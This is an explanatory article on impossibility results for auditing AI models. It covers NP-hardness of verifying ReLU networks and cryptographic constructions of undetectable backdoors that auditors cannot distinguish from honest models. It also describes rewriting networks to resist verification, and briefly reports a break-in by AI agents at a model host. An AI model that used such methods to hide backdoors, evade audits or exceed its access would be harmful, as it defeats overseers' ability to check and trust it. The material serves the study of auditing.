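# Worst-case and average-case hardness in impossibility results for auditing AI models

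## What does it mean to say that auditing a model is hard?

To audit an AI model is to examine how it behaves. The auditor is usually someone outside the company that trained the model, and checks whether it treats groups of people differently, whether it deceives or flatters its users, and whether the developer's claims about it are true. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about what no audit can do. A typical theorem is that no efficient procedure can decide whether a neural network contains a backdoor, a hidden way for its trainer to change its outputs. Each theorem covers only certain networks. Some proofs rely on a network that a mathematician built for the purpose, and others on one that a dishonest trainer picked. The networks that companies train and release may not resemble either kind.

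### Auditors, access and efficiency

Practising auditors mostly use "hard" in a different sense, to mean that companies withhold things from them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, seven agreed questions, and no way to query the main model involved. To measure how much access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho also trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. Queries and auditor size mattered more than access for estimating the gap in a classifier's average predictions between two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off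 the answer to one input as the answer to another.

A new law or a better contract could remove such obstacles. A computational impossibility result concerns the obstacles that remain even after the company has handed everything over. Goyal and colleagues note that their experimental scores are lower bounds, since a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. An impossibility theorem, however, has to cover every auditor, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it needs exact definitions.

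In these theorems, an auditor is an algorithm that receives a model, or only the right to query one, and must answer a fixed question about the model's behaviour. Each model it might receive is an instance of the question. The auditor may make random choices, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the model's size n, such as n² or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ. An n⁵ auditor counts as efficient even though it would need 10⁴⁵ steps on a model with a billion weights, which no computer will ever perform. A theorem that rules out every efficient auditor therefore rules out all the useful ones, along with many that are too slow to use.

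An auditor can have two main kinds of access to a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a white-box auditor as one that reads the complete description of the model, including its weights, and a black-box auditor as one that can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box auditor can also run the model, so a task that is too hard for every white-box auditor is too hard for every black-box auditor. The reverse is not true, as an example below shows. In practice, access is often somewhere in between, for instance when an auditor sees the model's internal scores but not its weights.

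The last term to define is NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does this network ever produce an output above 10?" is typically such a question, because an input that produces such an output is a proof, and running the network checks it. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The algorithm in this definition must also be correct on every instance, and much of what follows depends on that condition.

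### Three questions an auditor might ask

An input is bad if the auditor would count the model's output on it as a failure. An auditor might want to know whether any bad input exists (the existence question), to find one (the search question), or to know whether the trainer tampered with the model (the tampering question). People conflate these questions, but they can differ enormously in difficulty.

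Suppose a network accepts two whole numbers greater than 1 and misbehaves exactly when their product equals a certain 600-digit number M stored in its weights. A white-box auditor can read M and run a standard fast test for whether it is prime. This settles whether a bad input exists, because one exists exactly when M is not prime. To find the bad input, the auditor must factor M, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. The auditor can easily tell that someone tampered with the network, because ordinary training does not leave a 600-digit multiplication check behind. A black-box auditor would see only normal outputs, so it could not tell whether a bad input exists, find one, or detect the tampering.

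Goldwasser and colleagues proved a theorem of this same form. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, for any training procedure there are altered models for which no efficient algorithm can find even one input where the altered model and the original disagree. This holds even for an algorithm that reads the altered model in full, although reading it may well reveal that somebody altered it.

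Image classifiers commonly have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change that makes the model give a wrong answer. If every network from a training run has some, then finding that they exist in a particular network is no evidence of tampering. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an informal web note, makes a similar criticism of research on inserted backdoors, arguing that one more hardly matters in a model that is already full of them.

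An auditor that finds a bad input whenever one exists has also answered the existence question. Apart from this, a result about one question does not carry over to another without a separate proof, and even a small change of wording can matter. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) compared two versions of the existence question. The familiar version is whether any input near a given one changes the network's answer. The other is whether a single patch, built from a finite set of values, can force the same answer on every input that carries it. Wurm proved that the patch question is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes with NP near the bottom.

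### Three claims about hardness

Even with the question fixed, "auditing is hard" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the networks come from. One source is the honest distribution H, which covers the models that a stated training algorithm produces when run as specified, with probabilities that come from its random choices (such as the starting weights). Another is the planted distribution P, which covers the models produced by a trainer who builds in a hidden property. A denotes an efficient auditor, N a network, A(N) the auditor's answer and q(N) the correct answer. A theorem might then establish any of three different things.

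1. The worst-case claim: for every efficient auditor there is some network that it gets wrong. In symbols, ∀A ∃N: A(N) ≠ q(N).

2. The planted-model claim: there is a planted distribution that defeats every efficient auditor on average. If a fair coin decides whether N comes from H or from P, no auditor names the source much more than half the time. In symbols, ∃P ∀A: Pr[A names the source of N] ≤ 1/2 + ε, where ε shrinks very fast as n grows.

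3. The trained-model claim: every efficient auditor is wrong on a substantial share of honestly trained networks. In symbols, ∀A: Pr[A(N) ≠ q(N)] ≥ δ, where N comes from H and δ is some fixed share such as one tenth.

In the worst-case claim, the network comes after the auditor, so each auditor may fail on a different network. In the planted-model claim, the distribution comes first, so all auditors must fail on that one distribution. The trained-model claim has no ∃ because the training algorithm fixes H in advance, and whoever proves the theorem can't pick convenient networks. The trained-model claim also makes sense only for the existence and search questions, because every network in H is untampered by definition and an auditor that always answers "not tampered" is never wrong about H.

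The trained-model claim implies the worst-case claim, since an auditor that is wrong on a tenth of all trained networks is wrong on at least one. The reverse does not follow, though most readers would like to reason that way.

### From one bad case to the typical case

Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 networks, 997 came out of ordinary training and 3 are contrived. An auditor answers the existence question correctly on the 997 and wrongly on the 3. It fails by the worst-case standard because it gets at least one network wrong, but how often it is right depends on where the networks come from. If they are drawn at random from the set, it is right 99.7% of the time. If they all come from ordinary training, and ordinary training never produces anything like the contrived three, it is right 100% of the time. If a hostile trainer submits only those three, it is right 0% of the time.

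A set of 1,000 is too small for real hardness, because a table of 1,000 stored answers would settle every case. The formal claims therefore concern infinite families of networks of growing size, but the same logic applies. According to *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008), Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity on the observation that many NP-hard problems might still be easy on most inputs, or on most inputs of practical relevance. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that every efficient algorithm for a worst-case hard problem makes infinitely many mistakes, while every efficient algorithm for a problem that is hard on average makes mistakes on a set of inputs with noticeably large probability.

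They also distinguish algorithms that sometimes return a wrong answer from those that are never wrong but sometimes return "don't know". An auditor that replied "don't know" on the 3 contrived networks would have the same 99.7% score and would be far safer for a client to rely on.

Whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness is a central open problem for NP, as Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. They count a 2021 result by Shuichi Hirahara as the first significant progress in a long time. He showed that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy were easy on average, then each would have an algorithm that works on all inputs in time 2 to the power O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. Bogdanov and Trevisan had earlier proved, under standard assumptions, that a large class of proof techniques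 cannot establish the implication for NP-complete problems. Mathematicians have proved it for certain lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, but nobody has shown those problems to be NP-complete.

Even a successful link from worst-case to average-case hardness would only show hardness on *some* distribution, which can mean very little. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a theorem of Levin, Li and Vitányi about one distribution, which weights each input by the length of the shortest program that prints it. If an efficient algorithm solves a decidable problem on all but 1/n³ of this distribution, the problem is easy on every input. So if any distribution is allowed, average-case hardness follows almost automatically from worst-case hardness. Theorists therefore usually insist on samplable distributions, meaning those that an efficient randomised program can generate.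 Honest and planted distributions both qualify, because a training run is such a program, but a samplable distribution can still be far from typical.

### Measuring how well an auditor detects tampering

For the tampering question, the share of correct answers is a poor measure. Return to the 1,000 networks, and suppose that the 3 contrived ones are planted and the other 997 honest. An auditor that always outputs "honest" scores 99.7% and has detected nothing. Cryptographers use the distinguishing advantage instead, which is how much more often the auditor outputs "planted" on planted models than on honest ones:

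Adv(A) = | Pr[A(N) = "planted", N from P] − Pr[A(N) = "planted", N from H] |

The auditor that always outputs "honest" has advantage 0 − 0 = 0. An auditor that flags 2 of the 3 planted networks and wrongly flags 10 of the 997 honest ones has advantage 2/3 − 10/997, or about 0.657. This second auditor is right on 989 of the 1,000 networks, fewer than the first auditor's 997, but it is clearly the better detector. If a fair coin decided whether it received a planted or an honest network, it would correctly identify which kind it had with probability 1/2 + 0.657/2, or about 83%.

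Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The definition is this strict because an auditor with a small advantage can examine many models from the same trainer and pool its verdicts. With an advantage of 1/n, the pooled verdict becomes reliable after roughly n² models, but if the advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of models is enough.

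### From planted models to trained ones

The planted-model claim is much stronger than the worst-case claim in one respect, since it means that auditors have no useful way to detect planted networks even on average. But it does not imply the trained-model claim. Suppose that honest training produces only networks with no bad inputs, that every planted network has some, and that no efficient auditor can tell the two sources apart. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this case, with an idealised training algorithm that guarantees robust classifiers. The planted-model claim then holds, but an auditor that always answers "no bad input exists" is right about every honestly trained network, so the trained-model claim is false for the question of whether a bad input exists.

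To get from one to the other, somebody would have to show that honest training produces a substantial share of each kind of network, and that efficient auditors cannot tell them apart. Suppose a fifth of honestly trained networks have a bad input and nobody can efficiently separate them from the rest. An auditor that flags a share p of all networks must then flag about the same share of each group. Its error rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which is never below 20%. That would be the trained-model claim. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* lists this as a separate problem from detecting inserted backdoors and describes it as "conjectured to be easy", but gives no reasons.

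Theorems about planted models and theorems about the worst case are not interchangeable. Wurm writes that his own theorem and the backdoor theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other, because a problem high in the polynomial hierarchy may still have easy instances, and an undetectable backdoor does not establish how hard the worst case is.

Which of the three claims is needed to establish a limit on auditing depends partly on who chooses the model. An auditor who suspects the trainer has reason to worry about planted models, however rare they are in ordinary training. If the auditor trusts the training run and wants to know what it produced, only the trained-model claim would be a real obstacle.

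## What do worst-case results prove about auditing?

The simplest worst-case theorem about auditing concerns networks with one hidden layer. An auditor receives the full description of such a network and a number T, and must decide whether any input makes the output reach T. If large outputs are the bad ones, this is the existence question. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every efficient auditor gets some of these networks wrong. The proof is short enough to give in full, and it shows what the hard networks look like.

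### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. A clause joins three literals with "or" (∨), where a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The proof converts any formula into a network whose output can reach a certain threshold exactly when such an assignment exists. An efficient auditor for these networks would therefore give an efficient algorithm for 3SAT.

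Each hidden unit in the network applies relu(z) = max(0, z) to a weighted sum of the inputs. Each variable of the formula becomes one input x, with +1 standing for true and −1 for false. But an input can be any real number, so the network needs a way to reward exact values of +1 and −1. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* does this with four hidden units per variable:

r(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − 2·relu(x − 1) − 2·relu(−x − 1)

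Between −1 and 1, the last two terms are zero and the first two add up to |x|. Outside that range, the total is |x| − 2(|x| − 1) = 2 − |x|. The reward rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ±1 and then falls, so +1 and −1 are the only inputs that give the full reward.

Each clause adds one more hidden unit, whose output the output layer subtracts as a penalty. For the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, the penalty is relu(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2). When the inputs are all ±1, each false literal adds 1 to the sum −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and each true literal subtracts 1. The penalty is therefore relu(3 − 2) = 1 if all three literals are false, and 0 if at least one is true, because the sum is then at most 1.

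The network's output F is the sum of all the rewards minus all the penalties, and the threshold is n. An input reaches n only if it gets every reward in full and no penalty, which means it encodes a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment, written in +1s and −1s, reaches n.

Take this formula with three variables and three clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

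Its network has 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 hidden units. The three penalties are relu(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2), relu(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2) and relu(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2), and the threshold is 3.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Rewards | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, −0.5) | 1 + 1 + 0.5 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 + 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
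| (2, 1, 1) | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula, and the output reaches 3. Making x₃ false breaks the third clause and lowers the output by 1. Moving x₃ to −0.5 halves the penalty but reduces the reward by the same amount. Setting x₂ to 0, which is neither true nor false, removes the penalty but loses a whole reward.

If a formula has no satisfying assignment and each clause uses three different variables, no input can produce an output above n − 1. The signs of an input's coordinates set each variable to true or false (0 can count as either), and at least one clause is false under that assignment. If the three coordinates in that clause have sizes a, b and c, their rewards total at most a + b + c and the penalty is at least a + b + c − 2, so together they contribute at most 2. The other n − 3 coordinates contribute at most 1 each, so the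 output is at most n − 1. The highest possible output is therefore exactly n for a satisfiable formula and at most n − 1 for any other, so even an auditor that only estimates it to within 0.4 would solve 3SAT.

### How far the proof reaches

The original result of this kind is in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which showed that verifying even simple properties of relu networks is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and also in NP. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* extends the one-layer version to larger models, pointing out that detection is also NP-hard for any architecture that contains such a layer, including the transformers behind today's language models. An auditor that handled every possible transformer would have to handle one whose weights encode a formula. But the possible transformers include every setting of the weights, and hardly any of those settings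 could result from training.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studied whether a little noise makes the hard networks easy to verify. He added independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of a network. He proved that, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, no verifier can always be right for all starting networks and have an average running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits in its weights and the inverse of the noise level. This is probably because noise well below the gap between n and n − 1 leaves the formula readable. The theorem does not cover weights that come from training, because an adversary still chooses the network to which the noise is added.

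Researchers have also classified questions closer to what auditors ask. Wurm formalised eight security properties, and three of them turned out to be as hard as ordinary verification:

- monotonicity, for example that a credit model's risk score never falls when a risk factor rises;
- counterfactual fairness, meaning that changing a protected attribute never changes the decision;
- non-interference, meaning that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input.

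All three are co-NP-complete for relu networks. Co-NP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems whose "no" answers have short proofs (here, a counterexample). An existing verifier can therefore check these properties once somebody writes a translation. Detecting a backdoor patch is harder. Wurm shows that no method can always settle it with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most theorists doubt.

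Several of Wurm's proofs rely on one network that counts how many clauses of a formula an input satisfies. In his encoding, an input of ½ makes a variable and its negation both false, so a search over continuous patch values can report a backdoor in a network built from the trivially true formula u ∨ ¬u ∨ u, even though no patch of 0s and 1s would work. Wurm suggests that this may explain why some detectors that use gradient search reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

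A hardness proof can also rest on cases an auditor would never care about. Wurm proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given range of outputs pins down the input that produced it, which matters for privacy. In his reduction, though, the "yes" cases are networks that never produce those outputs. He notes that an unreachable output raises no privacy question, and leaves open whether the problem remains hard without such cases.

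### Certifying a model from examples alone

NP-hardness limits computing time, but a black-box auditor can face a limit on the number of examples, which more computing power would not lift. Suppose a client wants proof that a model computes exactly the intended function, and the auditor can only compare the model's outputs with known correct answers. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) call a set of examples a certificate if the intended function is the only one in a given class that fits them all.

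They prove their lower bound by counting. Choose t of the input bits, which can take 2^t patterns. For each pattern, build an impostor that agrees with the intended function everywhere except on some inputs with that pattern. No input has two patterns, so each example rules out at most one impostor, and a certificate needs at least 2^t examples, or about 10¹⁵ when t = 50. An impostor needs surprisingly little extra capacity. In threshold circuits, whose gates fire when a weighted sum is large enough, it needs one additional gate. In the transformers they analyse, it needs one additional attention head and six more coordinates in the model's internal state.

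The theorem applies to every intended function in the smaller class, including those that were easy to certify before the class was enlarged, so it does not depend on a contrived target. It does depend on contrived impostors, which the auditor has to rule out only because the larger class contains them. If training never produced them, far fewer examples might be enough to certify the intended function. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis list this as an open question.

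Even if the model may err on polynomially many inputs, certificates can still need exponentially many examples. Polynomially many examples suffice if it may err on a fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, but 1% of 2ⁿ inputs is exponentially many mistakes.

They also tested honestly trained models. For each of three number lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits), they trained 150 small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two numbers was right. Every model first passed training and validation checks, each on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, where it had to accept the correct sum and reject every version with one wrong bit. On held-out pairs, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made mistakes.

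The faulty 12-bit models made a median of 15.5 errors on a test set of about 59 million inputs. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models erred on the same input. Ten well-chosen inputs would expose all ten models, but an auditor drawing inputs at random would need 3,010,601, about 96% of the 10-bit test set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all.

This is real evidence that ordinary training can leave faults that random testing misses. It is much weaker evidence that finding those faults is computationally hard, because uniform sampling is about the simplest strategy available. When Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested only the correct sum and the versions with an error in one of the three highest bits, they still found 90.3% of the distinct error locations for the 10-bit models with a third of the inputs. An auditor who could read the weights might do even better.

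### Fairness audits that work despite a hardness proof

In fairness auditing, researchers audited real data despite having proved that the problem is hard in the worst case. Suppose that half of all loan applicants are men and half belong to group A, independently of sex. A classifier accepts only men in group A and women in group B, and it accepts all of them. Men, women, group A and group B each have an acceptance rate of 50%, so checking one attribute at a time reveals no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every woman in group A. Combinations of 20 yes-or-no attributes define 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, subgroups, because each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored.

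Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) that searching for a mistreated subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner must find a rule in a fixed class of simple rules that predicts a set of labels slightly better than a trivial guess, if the class contains one that does noticeably better. The two problems are linked because a rule that picks out a subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate also helps to predict the classifier's decisions. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes of rules.

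But people routinely solve learning problems with heuristics, and the equivalence means that the same heuristics can be used for auditing. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for mistreated subgroups in a dataset about crime in US communities. The regression found subgroups with unequal false positive rates, and retraining to correct for them reduced the measured unfairness but also lowered accuracy. Anyone can check a subgroup that the heuristic finds, but if it finds none, a mistreated subgroup may still exist.

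### Hard formulas and easy ones

3SAT has a similar history. Engineers who check chips and software routinely give SAT solvers formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more, and often get an answer quickly. But large random 3SAT formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and near that point a solver may fail to prove that a random formula with only several hundred variables has no solution. The worst-case theorem applies equally to both kinds of formula, so it cannot explain the difference.

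The reduction shows that some networks are as hard to audit as the hardest formulas, but not whether training tends to produce networks that resemble the engineers' formulas, the random ones, or neither. Katz and colleagues compared their algorithm to SAT solvers, and expected it to perform poorly in the worst case but often reasonably well in practice.

They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 relu units. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20, in a single layer. A naive verifier checks each unit both on and off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and many units never need splitting. If a unit's input stays positive throughout the region being checked, relu leaves it unchanged, and if it stays negative, the unit outputs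 zero. In the 15-unit network above, by contrast, the auditor must consider all real inputs, and every unit can be either on or off.

### How verifiers perform on trained networks

An annual contest measures how far this approach has come. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or producing a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It calculates bounds on what each unit can output and splits into cases where the bounds are too loose. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

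| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% |
| Image classification, short time limits (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |

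The ACAS Xu row shows the most striking progress. In the original 2017 work, some of these instances took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, although the problem is still NP-complete. Network size alone does not explain which instances are difficult, since the image generators are often far larger than the CIFAR-100 networks but have only 5 inputs, compared with 3,072.

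The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on trained networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One set of 100 networks was not trained but built to encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the reduction above, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance. On the other hand, some contributors made their benchmarks harder by removing easy instances, such as the CIFAR-100 images that a basic method could already verify.

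One benchmark does come with unfiltered figures. Its contributor trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. The failure rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, and in one pair of classifiers, widening the network more than doubled the rate. This is the closest the contest comes to measuring hardness on an honest distribution, and most cases were easy. But the classifiers were trained with a method that makes networks easier to verify, and the benchmark tested only whether tiny changes to a single image can alter its label.

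A trainer could also deliberately make a network harder to verify. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that fewer units are always on or always off, which makes verification harder without changing the network's output on any input. An auditor who receives weights from an untrusted company therefore can't assume that the verifier will work as well on them as it has on ordinary networks.

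All of these networks are tiny compared with frontier models. The largest in the contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and a language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger. The contest includes vision transformers, which belong to the same family of architecture as modern language models. Some of the image generators in the table use them, but the two models in the benchmark devoted to them have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The questions are also narrower. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that reads the list. To verify that a chatbot never deceives its users, somebody would first have to define "deceives" as a mathematical condition on the network's outputs, and no benchmark in the contest attempts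 anything similar.

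## Are the cryptographic results about undetectable backdoors worst-case or average-case?

The results are average-case. The theorems concern models that a dishonest trainer produces at random, and no efficient auditor can recognise those models much better than by guessing. The theorems therefore can't be dismissed by arguing that hard cases are rare. A better objection is that, when the auditor can read the weights, the proofs cover only a few kinds of honest model, which don't closely resemble the models companies release.

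### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank supplies the data and specifies a training algorithm, Train. A dishonest company instead runs a different algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's decision by slightly changing a loan application, for example the last digits of the requested amount, so the company could sell approvals.

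Train produces the honest distribution H, and Backdoor produces the planted distribution P. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every distribution of training data, every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage in distinguishing H from P. The definition has a white-box and a black-box version.

A backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one. If honest classifiers were right 97% of the time and backdoored ones 95%, an auditor could tell them apart with a few thousand test cases. So the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

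The probabilities in the definition run over the trainer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the key, so undetectability is an average-case property. An auditor that catches 1% of backdoored models and never accuses an honest trainer has an advantage of 0.01. If its advantage stayed at 0.01 as models grew, the backdoor would not count as undetectable. A worst-case theorem, by contrast, can hold even if an auditor catches 99.9% of backdoored models.

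The adversary chooses the distribution P, and will naturally choose the tampering method that is hardest to detect. But P is fixed before the auditor is chosen, as in every planted-model claim, so the auditor may have been designed solely to catch that method, with everything it needs except the key.

### Why an NP-hard problem is not enough

Not every hard problem can hide a backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a simple attempt that fails. In this attempt, every model without a backdoor contains a logical formula that no assignment satisfies, while every backdoored model contains one that some assignment does satisfy, and that assignment is the key to the backdoor. The attempt assumes that an auditor can't tell the two kinds of formula apart because satisfiability is NP-hard.

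But suppose the trainer always uses the same satisfiable formula, with n variables. Then consider 2ⁿ auditors, each of which checks a different assignment stored in its code. All of them are fast, and at least one succeeds every time. Undetectability requires every efficient auditor to fail, so one success rules it out, even if nobody knows which auditor succeeds. The same argument applies to any single backdoored network, because some auditor has a copy of that network in its code and flags any network that matches. Only a distribution over networks can therefore be hard to detect in this sense.

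The trainer would therefore need a way to draw formulas at random so that every efficient algorithm fails on them. NP-hardness doesn't provide one. Today's solvers fail on some random 3SAT formulas, but nobody has shown that NP-hardness makes those formulas hard for every efficient algorithm.

Cryptographers therefore start from problems they believe are hard on random instances. Kalavasis and colleagues replace the formula with a pseudorandom generator. This function stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

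### How a detector would become a solver

Each proof shows that an efficient detector would give an efficient algorithm for a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. The clearest case concerns random Fourier feature networks, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. These networks have one hidden layer, whose units compute cosines. An honest trainer draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and fits only the output weights to the data.

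The planted distribution differs only in the hidden weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares the Gaussian distribution to a fuzzy high-dimensional ball, and the planted one to a stack of "Gaussian pancakes", which looks like the same ball except for stripes visible from a single direction, which is the key. Detecting the stripes is a form of CLWE, the continuous version of learning with errors. Cryptographers believe CLWE is hard because an efficient solution would also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case.

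Now suppose that an efficient auditor flags 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones. A cryptographer wants to know whether a batch of random vectors has stripes. She uses the vectors as the hidden weights of a network, fits the output weights in the usual way, and gives the network to the auditor. If the vectors are ordinary Gaussians, the network is honest, and the auditor flags it with probability 50%. If they have stripes, the network is distributed exactly like a backdoored one, and the probability is 60%. She can therefore detect stripes with the auditor's advantage of 0.1. Fitting the output weights is efficient, so her method is too, which contradicts the assumption that detecting stripes is hard.

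The argument does not depend on how the auditor works, so it applies both to spectral methods, an existing family of statistical tests for backdoors, and to interpretability tools not yet invented. It also works for any training data and any efficient way of fitting the output weights, because the cryptographer does the same thing in both cases. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer reveals the random numbers used to generate the weights, unless the client can check that they were random.

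### The theorems side by side

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results of this kind in 2022, and Kalavasis and colleagues added another in 2024.

| Source | Auditor's access | Honest models | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Black-box | Any classifier, from any training procedure | Secure digital signatures exist, which follows if one-way functions exist |
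| Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | CLWE, which follows from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems for quantum algorithms |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | One hidden layer of random relu units | Sparse PCA, which follows from the average-case hardness of planted clique |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Deep networks that the honest trainer obfuscates before release | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

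The black-box theorem is the broadest of these results. Its proof uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign messages but anyone can check the signatures. An auditor that found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree would have forged a signature. The original model can be any classifier, even a single fixed one, because the proof needs randomness only in the choice of key. The theorem therefore applies to realistic models too.

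The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to auditors who can query the model but not read it. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model, so the theorem is a reason to demand the weights. The inputs must also be longer than a signature. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has only about a billion possible inputs, and an auditor could try them all.

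The relu theorem depends on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that a set of random vectors varies slightly more than expected along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The theorem's honest training algorithm draws the hidden weights at random, averages the outputs of the hidden units, and fits only one number to the data, the threshold above which the classifier outputs yes.

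For any input of length 1, the expected output of a random ReLU unit is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, regardless of the input's direction. With 10,000 units, the average will typically be within 0.01 of that for any given input, so the threshold can only separate inputs by small random differences. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this algorithm as a rough heuristic or a starting point for further training. The backdoor can only change a no to a yes, and they give only a sketch of the proof.

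### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

The 2024 theorem covers deep networks, but it redefines honest training to include obfuscating the network. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but is very hard to understand. In the "honest obfuscated pipeline" of Kalavasis and colleagues, the trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates), obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network. They argue that a company might want to do this to protect its trade secrets and training data.

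The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An honest circuit and a backdoored one do not compute the same function, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. The proof can instead compare both with a third circuit, whose backdoor no key can activate.

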